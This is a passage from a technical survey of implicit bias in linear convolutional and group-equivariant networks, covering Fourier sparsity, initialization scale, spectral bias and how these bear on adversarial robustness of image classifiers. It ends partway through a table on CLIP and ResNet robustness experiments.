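The proof starts from Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem that the layer weights approach a stationary point of the small-weights problem. At such a point, an equation gives each layer's Fourier matrix in terms of the others and ẑ, the transform of the weighted sum of support vectors. Lawrence and colleagues multiplied these equations in the right order and found that ẑ and β̂ share the singular vectors for which β̂ has a nonzero singular value σ. The corresponding singular value of ẑ is proportional to σ^(2/L − 1), and so to the slope of the penalty σ^(2/L).

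### Which depths the theorems cover

The informal version of the result mentions no restriction on depth, but the formal theorems differ.

| Group | Depth | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Finite and commutative | Two or more layers | A condition on the starting weights |
| Any finite group | Three or more layers | The loss tends to zero, and weights and gradients converge in direction |
| Any finite group | Two layers | The same, plus a bound on the singular values of ẑ |
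| Infinite, with band-limited inputs | Two or more layers | As for finite groups, plus real Fourier entries |

The commutative case follows from a theorem in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*. Every finite commutative group is a product of cyclic groups (shifts around a circle), so its Fourier transform is a discrete Fourier transform in several dimensions, and convolution multiplies the coefficients one by one. The theorem requires this structure but does not assume convergence. For non-commutative groups, some Fourier coefficients are matrices and convolution multiplies them as matrices, so that case needed a separate proof with stronger assumptions.

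The condition on the starting weights requires every earlier layer to have a larger coefficient than the last layer at each frequency. Lawrence and colleagues write that random Gaussian weights meet this condition with high probability. This seems wrong if all layers have the same scale, because the first layer of a two-layer network would then have the larger coefficient at any one frequency only half the time. Starting the last layer at zero would satisfy the condition.

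The two-layer result also assumes that no singular value of ẑ exceeds 1. This corresponds to the condition at inactive frequencies, which Gunasekar and colleagues proved for ordinary convolution. Lawrence and colleagues believe a finer analysis would prove it for other groups too. The missing proof matters for robustness because two layers is the only depth at which the penalty is a norm and duality applies.

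### Infinite groups

The rotations of a sphere form an infinite group, so a function on this group has infinitely many Fourier coefficients, too many for a computer to store. Practical networks therefore band-limit their inputs and filters by keeping only a finite set of representations, usually those that vary slowly over the group. The network then multiplies a finite number of matrices, whose entries are the trainable weights, and the earlier proof applies almost unchanged.

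For this case, Lawrence and colleagues also assume that all the Fourier entries are real numbers. The resulting bias selects among the representations that the designer kept when band-limiting.

### Perturbations that a two-layer network would resist

The duality lemma that Faghri and colleagues applied to ordinary convolution also applies here. Lawrence and colleagues neither state nor test this consequence, and it depends on their extra assumption for two layers. Under that assumption the limit is the separator with the smallest sum of singular values, weighted by d_ρ. The dual of this norm, up to a constant, is

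$$\|\delta\|=\max_\rho\ \sigma_{\max}\big(\hat\delta(\rho)\big),$$

the largest singular value in any Fourier matrix of the perturbation. A two-layer network would therefore be maximally robust to an attacker who must keep every singular value of every Fourier matrix below a limit.

Such an attacker may use all representations at once, and all directions within each matrix. A change of c to one entry of x has size c in this norm. The same change to all six entries has size 6c, because it falls entirely on the trivial representation.

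Suppose the only training example is x = (2, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0) with label +1. Its scalar coefficients are 1 and −1, and its 2×2 matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 2. The predictor that minimizes the implicit penalty of the two-layer group convolutional network uses only the direction with singular value 4, so β = (2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1)/8. A fully connected linear network approaches x/7. The table lists the smallest successful perturbation of x in four norms.

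| Network | Largest singular value | Entry-ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Entry-ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer group convolutional | 4 | 4 | 2.31 | 1 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 3.5 | 2.65 | 1.4 |

The gains and losses resemble those of ordinary full-width convolution. The group network is a third more resistant to the dual attack, but an attacker who can change every entry slightly needs a perturbation 29% smaller.

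### Low rank in Fourier space means density in real space

A function and its Fourier transform cannot both be concentrated. Lawrence and colleagues quote a version of this principle that Meshulam proved for finite groups in 1992:

$$|\mathrm{supp}\,\beta|\cdot\sum_\rho d_\rho\,\mathrm{rank}\,\hat\beta(\rho)\ \ge\ |G|,$$

where supp β is the set of non-zero entries of β. Write s for the sum over representations. The predictor (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has one non-zero entry and s = 1 + 1 + 2·2 = 6, so it meets the bound exactly. A predictor that uses only one direction of the 2×2 matrix has s = 2 and needs at least three non-zero entries. The one in the table has six.

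A bias towards low rank thus produces predictors that depend on many entries of the input. Meshulam's bound counts every nonzero entry, however small, so it does not by itself limit robustness. But the calculation for ordinary frequencies also works with this s, and shows that the smallest successful entry-ℓ∞ perturbation is at most √(s/|G|) times the smallest ℓ2 one.

A stronger inequality in the paper's appendix, credited to Kuperberg, bears on robustness directly:

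$$\frac{\|\beta\|_1}{\|\beta\|_\infty}\cdot\frac{\sum_\rho d_\rho\sum_i\sigma_i(\hat\beta(\rho))}{\max_\rho\sigma_{\max}(\hat\beta(\rho))}\ \ge\ |G|.$$

The first fraction is the size of the smallest successful perturbation in the entry-ℓ1 norm divided by the size of the smallest in the entry-ℓ∞ norm. The second is small when the predictor is concentrated in a few singular values, and the first must then be large. For the group network in the table, the fractions are 4 and 2, and their product, 8, exceeds the required minimum of 6.

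As with ordinary frequencies, whether this bias improves accuracy on new data depends on the true predictor. Lawrence and colleagues expect it to help with natural images on a sphere, because a few slowly varying patterns often describe such images well, but their experiments use only training data.

### Experiments with linear networks

All the linear experiments trained three-layer networks by gradient descent on the exponential loss. Each compared a group convolutional network with an ordinary convolutional network of the same input size and a fully connected one. Lawrence and colleagues multiplied out the layers and tracked the norm of β in both Fourier and real space during training.

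The simplest test used D8, the group of eight symmetries of a square (the number counts the group's members, so the triangle's group is D6), with random Gaussian vectors as inputs. The group network's Schatten norm fell towards the lowest value possible for any predictor that fits the data, as estimated by solving a convex relaxation. The other two networks fitted the data equally well but did not become sparse in the Fourier space of D8.

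A second test used handwritten 1s and 5s from MNIST and a group of 6,272 members that combines shifts, quarter turns and reflections of 28 by 28 images. The group network again had the smallest Fourier norm. A third test used a group of 200 members with matrices as large as 8×8, and the networks were trained on ten Gaussian points.

For D60, the 60 symmetries of a regular 30-sided polygon, they also plotted the individual coefficients. This group has four scalar representations and fourteen with 2×2 matrices. After training, most of the group network's matrices were close to zero. The entries within each active matrix were roughly equal, and a 2×2 matrix with four equal entries has rank one. The same predictor was dense in real space. The ordinary convolutional network was partly sparse in these coordinates, probably because the cyclic group has some similar representations. The fully connected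 network showed no sparsity.

These runs support the predicted penalty at a depth where the non-commutative theorem needs no extra assumption. They don't cover the two-layer case or include an adversarial attack.

### Experiments with ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, Lawrence and colleagues averaged the Fourier norm of the input gradient over the training points. With D60, ten training points and a fully connected last layer, the group network again reached a smaller norm than the alternatives. They saw a similar pattern on MNIST 0s and 5s with a network that averages over the group at the end.

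The most realistic test was to classify digits projected onto a sphere, using a spherical network, which responds to rotations of an image on a sphere. The network had a fixed first convolution, two trainable convolutions with 20 and 100 channels, and band limits of 5 and then 3. Training used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, because training with the exponential loss failed. The reported norm is the average of the norms of each channel in the first trainable convolution. The group network's norm was again smaller.

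Lawrence and colleagues call these tests exploratory. An average over training points gives little information about directions away from them, and showing that a network reaches a smaller norm than two other architectures is weaker evidence than showing that it converges to a known minimum. The captions also conflict about the data for the D60 test, with one giving ten Gaussian points and another ten distinct frequencies, and the D8 test has a similar discrepancy. This could matter because inputs with few frequencies can make a predictor sparse whatever the architecture.

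### Networks whose answers do not change under the symmetry

The networks in these theorems do not produce the same output for an image and its rotated copy, because their last layer has a separate weight for each member of the group. Lawrence and colleagues explain that a linear network of this kind with a strictly invariant output could use only the average of its input. Chen and Zhu (2023) object in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* that the result therefore cannot explain why equivariant networks generalise well.

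Chen and Zhu instead let the group act on ordinary input vectors, such as images whose pixels it rearranges, where an invariant classifier can do more than average all the entries. Their networks average over the group at the end, which removes the Fourier bias because each group filter then affects the score only through the sum of its weights over the group. The network therefore reduces to a fully connected linear network acting on x̄, the average of all transformed copies of x. Gradient flow converges to the invariant classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin if the training loss falls below 1 at some point and the group's transformations preserve Euclidean length.

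Chen and Zhu's other main result is that the invariant network converges to the same classifier as a fully connected linear network trained with data augmentation, meaning on all transformed copies of the training images. Take the image (2, 1, 1, 0) with label +1 and the group that either leaves an image alone or reverses it. The average of the two copies is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the invariant network approaches that predictor. Both the image and its mirror image then lie at ℓ2 distance 2 from the decision boundary. A fully connected network trained on the original alone puts the original at distance 2.45 and the mirror image at 0.82. Chen and Zhu prove that the smallest such distance over all copies is at least as large for the invariant network as for a fully connected network trained without the added copies.

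Symmetry can therefore lead to different kinds of robustness, depending on whether the last layer averages. A two-layer network without averaging would resist perturbations with small singular values in Fourier space, while one with averaging has the largest ℓ2 margin of any invariant classifier.

### Later work on group structure

Several papers find that individual neurons specialize in single representations even when no layer performs group convolution. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) studies a network with one hidden layer and squared activations that learns to combine two group elements. For groups with real representations, it proves that every neuron in a maximum-margin solution uses a single irreducible representation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse how training produces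 this specialization for any finite group. From a random start, each neuron almost surely keeps only one representation and its complex conjugate, and its Fourier matrices for those representations shrink to rank one. The analysis relies on an approximation that holds while the network's outputs are small.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose inputs are sequences of group elements. When the weights start very small, the networks learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each representation appears in the encoding of the inputs. In all these cases the symmetry comes from the task. The networks are nonlinear and compute no single β, so duality does not translate their low-rank weights into a robustness profile.

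Attacks on nonlinear image classifiers give more direct but less specific evidence. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025), convolutional networks with added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers were significantly more accurate on adversarial images than standard ones when neither had adversarial training, especially when separate branches handled rotation and scale. This gain could come from a low-rank Fourier bias, from a larger ℓ2 margin of the kind Chen and Zhu describe, or from some other effect of the added layers. Attacks limited by the largest singular value in each Fourier matrix would help distinguish these explanations.

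## Linear networks trained for a finite time or with squared loss

The theorems about convolution and other symmetries describe the direction of β after infinitely many steps of training on the exponential loss. Real training stops at a positive loss, when the starting weights can still influence the predictor. Squared loss compares each score with a target number, so the weights converge to finite values and the starting weights matter however long training lasts. In both cases, a full-width convolutional network can end up between the ℓ2 solution, which a fully connected network approaches, and the Fourier-sparse solution.

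### One formula for several architectures

*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* writes fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks in one form. An input x determines an array M(x) with one index for each of the L layers, and the score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_L}M(x)_{j_1\cdots j_L}\;v_1[j_1]\cdots v_L[j_L],$$

where v_l lists the weights of layer l. In a diagonal network, M(x) is zero except where all the indices are equal, and there it holds the corresponding entry of x. In a convolutional network, the entry at (j₁, …, j_L) is the pixel at position j₁ + … + j_L, counted round the circle. With two layers, the image (5, 3, 1, 3) gives a matrix with rows (5, 3, 1, 3), (3, 1, 3, 5), (1, 3, 5, 3) and (3, 5, 3, 1).

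The singular vectors of this matrix are the same sampled waves for every image. Its singular values, divided by √n, are the magnitudes of the image's Fourier coefficients: 6, 2, 2 and 0. Yun and colleagues define a class of architectures with this structure, in which the singular vectors are fixed and their coefficients depend linearly on the input. Every such network behaves like a diagonal network with these coefficients as its input coordinates. On separable data, gradient flow then approaches a stationary point of the ℓ_(2/L) margin problem in those coordinates. A designer could therefore build an architecture that favors sparsity under some other linear transformation. Networks with filters narrower than the image fall outside the class because their singular vectors change with the image.

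The theorem also proves that the loss tends to zero, which Gunasekar and colleagues had assumed. It requires the starting condition that Lawrence and colleagues used for commutative groups, in which the coefficients are larger in the earlier layers than in the last. Under gradient flow, the difference between the squared magnitudes in any two layers stays constant. The coefficients in the earlier layers therefore never reach zero, so the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is positive.

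The only remaining convergence assumption is that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction. Yun and colleagues claimed in the ICLR 2021 version that this assumption was unnecessary, but later withdrew the claim because of an error in the proof. Lawrence and colleagues' result for finite commutative groups therefore needs the assumption too.

### How the starting weights affect growth

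The effect of the starting weights is easiest to see with two layers and even images, which look the same when reflected about their first pixel. Even images have real Fourier coefficients. Suppose the filter starts with coefficient α at every frequency and the last layer starts at zero. Under gradient flow, the predictor then satisfies

$$\hat\beta_k=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\sinh(2G_k)$$

at every moment, where G_k is the total of ẑ_k, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to β at frequency k, over the training so far.

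While β̂_k is much smaller than α², the hyperbolic sine is almost linear, so the coefficient is about α²G_k and β moves as it would in a plain linear model. Once β̂_k is much larger than α², the hyperbolic sine is almost exponential, and a slightly larger G_k produces a much larger β̂_k. The linear phase (the kernel regime) favours the ℓ2 solution, and the exponential phase (the rich regime) favours the Fourier-ℓ1 solution.

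The loss function determines how far β̂ can grow. Squared loss fixes the scale of the scores, so the ratio of β̂ to α² settles at some value. The exponential loss lets the scores grow without limit, and β̂ eventually exceeds α², however large α is.

### Squared loss

For squared loss, Yun and colleagues proved that a convolutional network of any depth converges to the predictor that minimises a penalty on β̂ among those that fit every target exactly. The proof does not assume convergence, but it requires that the images are even, that the last layer starts at zero, and that the other layers all start with the same even weights, which have no zero Fourier coefficients. The penalty grows like |β̂_k| when the coefficient is large compared with the starting weights and like |β̂_k|² when it is small.

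Let α be the overall size of the starting weights and η_k the relative strength of frequency k in them. Up to a constant factor, the penalty approaches

$$\sum_k\frac{|\hat\beta_k|}{|\eta_k|^{L-2}}\ \text{ as } \alpha\to0,\qquad \sum_k\frac{\hat\beta_k^2}{\eta_k^{2L-2}}\ \text{ as } \alpha\to\infty.$$

With two layers and very small starting weights, the penalty is the Fourier-ℓ1 norm. In deeper networks, frequencies that start stronger are penalized less. Depth does not change the exponent, unlike with the exponential loss, where the penalty is ‖β̂‖_(2/L). If all frequencies start equally strong, even a deep network tends towards the solution with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm, and duality applies to that norm.

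Squared loss limits robustness in a different way. With targets of +1 and −1, the network's score on every training example must equal its target. The trained network has the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ margin among predictors that meet this constraint, but a separator that scores some examples beyond their targets may have a larger margin.

A fully connected linear network of any depth tends towards the predictor with the smallest ℓ2 norm as its starting weights shrink. Yun and colleagues compared fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks on a single example, x = (1, 2) with target 1. The solutions with the smallest ℓ2, pixel-ℓ1 and Fourier-ℓ1 norms are (0.2, 0.4), (0, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33), respectively. Each network ended where the theory predicted, and the endpoint depended less on the starting direction when the starting weights were smaller.

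Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out how small the starting weights must be. They studied diagonal networks in which each entry of β is a difference of two powers, so β can start at zero whatever the size of the weights. For two layers, polynomially large weights bring the solution close to the smallest ℓ2 norm, but a comparable guarantee for the smallest ℓ1 norm needs exponentially small weights. With three or more layers, polynomially small weights are enough for the ℓ1 guarantee. Training takes longer from small weights because it must move away from the stationary point where all weights are zero.

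Their analysis also shows that representation cost alone does not explain this bias. Choosing the solution whose weights lie nearest to the starting weights would impose a different penalty from the one gradient descent implicitly minimizes. That distance penalty approaches the ℓ1 norm much faster as the starting weights shrink.

### Frequencies that enter one after another

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied the path that training takes. In their simplest model, each coefficient σ is a product of N equal weights and has its own target σ\*. Under squared loss it obeys

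$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=\sigma^{\,2-2/N}\,(\sigma^*-\sigma).$$

With one layer, every coefficient covers the same fraction of the distance to its target in the same time. With two or more layers, coefficients grow slowly while they are small, and the ones with larger targets reach them first. If the starting values are small enough, one coefficient almost reaches its target before the next has noticeably moved.

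The table gives the largest starting value for which the stronger of two coefficients reaches 90% of its target before the weaker reaches 10%. The values come from solving the equation with the weaker coefficient's target set to 1.

| Stronger target | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| 1.2 | 0.00000000001 | 0.0006 |

Gissin and colleagues proved more generally that, as the targets approach each other, the starting value required for clearly separated stages shrinks exponentially in networks with two layers but only polynomially in networks with three or more. Such stages are therefore hard to see in a two-layer network unless some frequencies are much stronger than others.

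They also trained a three-layer circular convolutional network from small weights and plotted the five largest Fourier amplitudes of β. The amplitudes grew at different rates, the larger ones first, and the result was sparse. For classification, they argue that new coefficients become active until the active ones can separate the data, after which the gradients shrink and those coefficients stay larger than the rest.

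They tested this argument with diagonal networks on 200 random examples with 100 entries each, labelled by a vector with four non-zero entries. Deeper networks were more biased towards sparse predictors, and smaller starting weights also made the predictors sparser. The theorems for infinite training predict that the size of the starting weights does not affect the penalty, but these runs ended after a finite time.

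### How small the classification loss must become

Neither the size of the starting weights nor the final loss settles on its own which regime a classifier is in. At a loss of ε, the smallest training score is about ln(1/ε), so β has grown roughly in proportion to ln(1/ε). The starting weights produce coefficients of size about α^L. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, proved that comparing these two quantities locates the transition for L-layer diagonal networks. They let α grow and ε shrink together:

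- If ln(1/ε) grows more slowly than α^L, the predictor approaches the ℓ2 maximum-margin separator.
- If the two grow in proportion, it minimises a penalty between ℓ1 and ℓ2, the same kind of penalty that Woodworth and colleagues found for squared loss.
- If ln(1/ε) grows faster, it approaches the ℓ1 maximum-margin separator.

The second and third results require a stability condition, roughly that the support vectors do not change late in training. The condition can fail, especially with three or more layers, where the limit of infinite training minimises ℓ_(2/L) and can differ from the ℓ1 solution.

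Moroshko and colleagues measured how small the loss must be by training two-layer diagonal networks on three examples with three entries each. With α = 100, the loss had to fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ before the predictor moved away from the ℓ2 solution, and to about 10 to the power of minus four million before it came near the ℓ1 solution. With α = 1, coming near the ℓ1 solution still took a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is below the smallest positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. If the loss fell like 1/t, as it does for a plain linear classifier, an ordinary run would need around 10⁴³⁴ steps to get there. Moroshko and colleagues could simulate such losses only by dividing each gradient by the loss, which speeds up late training.

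Deeper networks do not need as small a loss to come close to the ℓ1 solution. Runs with 2, 3 and 10 layers showed this, and smaller starting weights had the same effect.

Yun and colleagues saw the same dependence on the starting weights in classification with two examples of two entries each. The theory predicts the same limit for all starting weights, but β still depended strongly on them after two million steps, when the loss was about 10⁻⁵.

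### The robustness of an unfinished run

A network whose training stops early or starts from large weights should therefore have a robustness profile closer to the ℓ2 solution's. The image (5, 3, 1, 3) with label +1 is even, so the hyperbolic sine formula gives its whole training path. The accumulated gradients G_k stay proportional to the image's Fourier coefficients, 6 : 2 : 0 : 2. The fully connected network withstands perturbations of this image up to 4.4 in Fourier-ℓ∞ and 3.67 in pixel-ℓ∞, and the two-layer convolutional network ends at 6 and 3. The table shows the convolutional network's values under squared loss with target 1, trained to convergence, and under exponential loss, stopped at a loss of 10⁻⁶.

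| Starting size α | Squared loss, Fourier-ℓ∞ | Squared loss, pixel-ℓ∞ | Exponential loss, Fourier-ℓ∞ | Exponential loss, pixel-ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.40 | 3.67 | 4.40 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 4.41 | 3.66 | 4.91 | 3.37 |
| 0.1 | 5.58 | 3.12 | 5.92 | 3.02 |
| 0.01 | 5.98 | 3.01 | 6.00 | 3.00 |

With α = 10, the convolutional network is as robust as the fully connected one, to two decimal places. With α = 0.01, it has almost the full robustness gain under Fourier-ℓ∞ and the full loss under pixel-ℓ∞.

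Training longer helps much less than starting from smaller weights. With α = 1, reducing the loss from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the Fourier-ℓ∞ value only from 4.91 to 5.18. With α = 0.1, the value is already 5.92 at a loss of 10⁻⁶. The profile in this example depends only on ln(1/ε)/α², so reaching 5.92 with α = 1 would require a loss of about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Convergence is even slower when two frequencies are almost equally strong. Here, the ratio of the slow cycle's coefficient to the constant pattern's shrinks like ln(1/ε) to the power −2/3. If the slow cycle were 90% as strong as the constant pattern in the image, the power would be −0.1.

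This slow convergence could explain the small robustness gap in Faghri's experiments and the excess weight norm of Jagadeesan and colleagues' full-width networks. However, the values in the table are calculated from the formula. A direct test would be to attack convolutional networks saved at several losses and starting sizes.

Early stopping does not always favour the ℓ2 profile. With α = 0.1, the Fourier-ℓ∞ value is already 5.58 when the score reaches 1, at a loss of 0.37. Moroshko and colleagues found that networks with small starting weights moved more directly towards the ℓ1 solution, without first approaching the ℓ2 one. One such network with three layers converged to a local minimum of the ℓ_(2/3) problem. A deep convolutional network with small starting weights could similarly become sparse early but use a frequency that gives poor robustness.

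The number of channels can matter too, although it does not change the representation cost for greyscale images. Woodworth and colleagues analysed diagonal networks in which each input entry has its own group of k hidden units. Increasing k at a fixed starting size moves the squared-loss solution towards the minimum-ℓ2-norm solution, much as multiplying α by √k would. A full-width convolutional network with k output channels has the same structure at each frequency, so extra channels should delay the sparse regime unless the starting weights shrink to compensate. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard starting weights put training at the edge of the kernel regime.

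## Networks that learn slow variation first, a different frequency bias

The biases described so far concern which spatial frequencies in an image a linear predictor uses. Spectral bias, also known as the frequency principle, concerns how quickly a network's output varies with its input. Networks tend to learn slow variation first. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call the first kind of frequency "image frequency" and the second "response frequency".

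### Fitting a sum of waves

Spectral bias is easiest to see when the input is a single number, so that there is no image at all. Xu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) to reproduce

$$f(x)=\sin x+\sin 3x+\sin 5x$$

from 201 evenly spaced points. During training, they compared the Fourier coefficients of the network's output with those of the target. The error in sin x shrank very quickly, the error in sin 3x much more slowly, and the error in sin 5x last.

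The three waves in this target are equally strong. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, also tried unequal strengths. They trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU units on a sum of ten sine waves with 5, 10, ..., 50 cycles between 0 and 1. In one version all the waves had the same amplitude, and in the other the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The network learned the slow waves first in both versions. In the linear convolutional network of Gissin and colleagues, by contrast, the strongest image frequencies grew first.

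### Why slow variation comes first

Rahaman and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. The Fourier transform of such a function falls off as a power of the response frequency, and its overall size is at most the number of linear pieces times the steepest slope. The product of the layers' weight norms limits that slope. Gradient descent increases these norms only gradually, so the network cannot express strong high frequencies until late in training. As expected, the weight norms rose as the network fitted faster waves.

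The same falloff makes the training signal weaker at high frequencies. Xu and colleagues worked this out for tanh units with small weights. At response frequency k, the Fourier transform of tanh(wx) has magnitude

$$\frac{\pi}{|w|\,\sinh\!\big(\pi |k|/2|w|\big)} .$$

The frequency-3 component is 6 times weaker than the frequency-1 component for w = 2, 24 times weaker for w = 1, and more than 500 times weaker for w = ½. Xu and colleagues proved that, for almost all sufficiently small weights, the lower of two unfitted frequencies contributes the larger gradient to every weight in the network. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the argument to deeper networks and other activation functions.

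In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) analysed very wide networks, which train much like a linear model with fixed features. Their error splits into components that shrink independently, each at its own rate. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the components that vary slowly across it shrink fastest.

The strength of the bias depends on the activation function. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the kinks in ReLU networks weaken it by letting a network represent non-smooth functions. The optimiser seems to matter less. Both regression experiments used Adam, and the proof of Fourier sparsity in linear convolutional networks does not hold for Adam. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same bias under quasi-Newton methods.

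### A fast pattern with a slow response

A linear predictor shows that image frequency and response frequency are independent. The predictor β = (½, −½, ½, −½) has the highest image frequency that four pixels allow, yet its score changes at a constant rate along any direction in input space. The Fourier transform of any linear score, taken over the input, is zero except at response frequency zero. Spectral bias therefore cannot explain why a linear network learns one β rather than another.

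The opposite combination is also possible. Let u be half the sum of the four pixels and v half their alternating sum, so that u measures the constant pattern and v the alternating one. The table lists four classifiers that each output the sign of a score, with the ℓ2 distance from the image (2, 1, 1, 0) to the nearest point where that sign changes.

| Score | Image frequency | Response frequency | Distance to the boundary |
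|---|---|---|---|
| u | lowest | zero | 2 |
| v | highest | zero | 1 |
| sin 20u | lowest | 20 | 0.042 |
| sin 20v | highest | 20 | 0.058 |

The classifier sin 20u responds only to overall brightness, and a tiny uniform change in brightness changes its prediction. The successful perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm has the lowest possible image frequency here, although the response frequency is high.

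### What each frequency implies about perturbation size

Xu and colleagues suggest that a network with strong high response frequencies may be open to adversarial examples, because a small change in a pixel can then produce a large change in the output. This happens with sin 20u. Conversely, if a score never exceeds M in absolute value and has no response frequency above k, Bernstein's inequality limits its slope to kM. No ℓ2 perturbation smaller than |s|/(kM) can then change the sign of an image's score s. For sin 20u, this guarantees a radius of 0.037, close to the true value of 0.042.

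Linear scores have no such limit, so a low response frequency does not guarantee that they are robust. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a logistic regression, which has a linear score, with small changes to every pixel. A classifier can thus be vulnerable without any rapid variation in its output, because its slope is large compared with its scores.

Image frequency affects the form of the best perturbation but does not by itself determine its size. The predictors behind u and v have the same dual norm for all five perturbation norms used earlier, so they are equally sensitive. They differ in distance to the boundary only because the image (2, 1, 1, 0) contains twice as much of the constant pattern as of the alternating one. Because photographs usually contain much less of the high frequencies than of the low ones, a classifier that depends on high frequencies will often have small scores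 relative to its sensitivity. Fourier sparsity concerns how many image frequencies β uses, not whether they are low or high.

Spectral bias is also of limited use for predicting how a network behaves on inputs unlike the training data. Rahaman and colleagues placed training points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained two networks that differed only in their starting weights. Both classified the points almost perfectly, but their predictions away from the curve differed considerably. An adversarial perturbation can likewise move an image away from the training data. Rahaman and colleagues also found that fast waves along the curve became easier to learn when the flower had more petals, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can still vary quickly along a winding curve.

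They also call low frequencies more robust than high ones, but they mean robust to changes in the weights. When they added random noise to a trained network's weights, the high response frequencies in its output changed most.

### Measuring response frequency in image classifiers

Computing a full Fourier transform over thousands of pixel values is impractical, so researchers measure response frequency indirectly. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels of two MNIST digits. The wave was a sine of the image's Euclidean length, so it depended on the whole image and had no particular pattern across the pixels. Slow waves worsened predictions on held-out digits, but fast waves barely affected the best result reached during training, because the network learned the true labels before the wave.

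Xu and colleagues trained networks, including the deep convolutional network VGG16, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the original labels. For analysis, they split the labels into a slow part, computed by averaging each label with those of nearby images, and a fast part, the remainder. The networks fitted the slow part sooner.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) extended the label-noise method to ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned sufficiently slow waves almost immediately but had not learned the fastest ones after 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given wave more readily.

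Their other method needs no retraining. They moved in a straight line from one held-out image to another, recorded the network's output at 50 to 100 points, and calculated how much of its variation was fast. As training continued on CIFAR-10, the output became smoother between images of the same class and less smooth between images of different classes. This gap in smoothness was larger in more accurate networks, and it widened with more training data, better data augmentation and self-distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an earlier copy. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap also grew during training, although variation within classes increased too in some architectures.

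Spectral bias thus varies across the input space. A network can become smoother around each class while its decision boundaries become sharper. This might help robustness, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did not attack their networks and left robustness to future work. A line between two photographs is also much longer than an adversarial perturbation and does not point in the direction an attacker would choose.

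One experiment by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues connects the two kinds of frequency. They replaced the wave in the image's length with a wave along one pixel pattern at a time, keeping the response frequency fixed. The network learned the wave most readily when the pattern had a low, but non-zero, image frequency. They suggest possible causes: training images vary more along these patterns, high-frequency patterns are weaker in photographs, or the convolutional architecture itself is biased toward low image frequencies. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

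### Where the two meanings run together

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, say that misconceptions about the two frequencies are widespread. They point out that the rule "low frequencies first" holds for response frequency, whereas the data set determines which image frequencies a network learns first. They rely on an earlier formula from Pinson and colleagues, in which a filter's strength at an image frequency grows in proportion to its current strength and to the strength of that frequency in the main patterns of the data set. Full-width linear networks have a similar growth rule. Because low image frequencies dominate most photographs, networks usually learn those first too, which makes the two biases easy to mistake for one.

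Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, ask whether Rahaman and colleagues' regression result also holds for classification, but they test bands of image frequencies, which is a different sense of frequency. They made four synthetic data sets of 32 by 32 images, each with one class that contained only frequencies from a single band. ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, learned that class first in all four, even when the band was the highest. The experiment shows that image-frequency preferences depend on the data, as He and colleagues say. It does not test Rahaman and colleagues' result, since separating images by a high-frequency pattern may require only a slowly varying function.

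*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) uses "spectral bias" in a different sense, to mean the sensitivity of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions, to middle and high image frequencies. This does not conflict with Rahaman and colleagues' finding, though it would sound like the reverse to a reader who knew the term only from their paper.

### Simplicity and robustness in CLIP models

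Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, did test robustness, also on CLIP models. They define a function's complexity through its higher derivatives, which concern response frequency. For images, however, they measure simplicity as the sensitivity of the model's score to low image frequencies divided by its sensitivity to high ones, arguing that using high-frequency features in natural images requires functions that vary rapidly. The alternating predictor is a counterexample because it is linear, like the constant predictor, but has the lowest possible value on their measure.

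In ResNets, they replaced ReLU units with a version that has an adjustable setting, where 1 gives ordinary ReLU and lower values give smoother units. In a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, they multiplied the scaling weights of the normalisation layers by a constant. After training each model further on CIFAR-10, they attacked it with pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.03, using PGD, which follows the gradient over several steps. They also used Pixle, an attack that needs only the model's scores. The table gives the simplicity ratio and the accuracy in percent.

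| Model and setting | Simplicity ratio | Clean images | PGD | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
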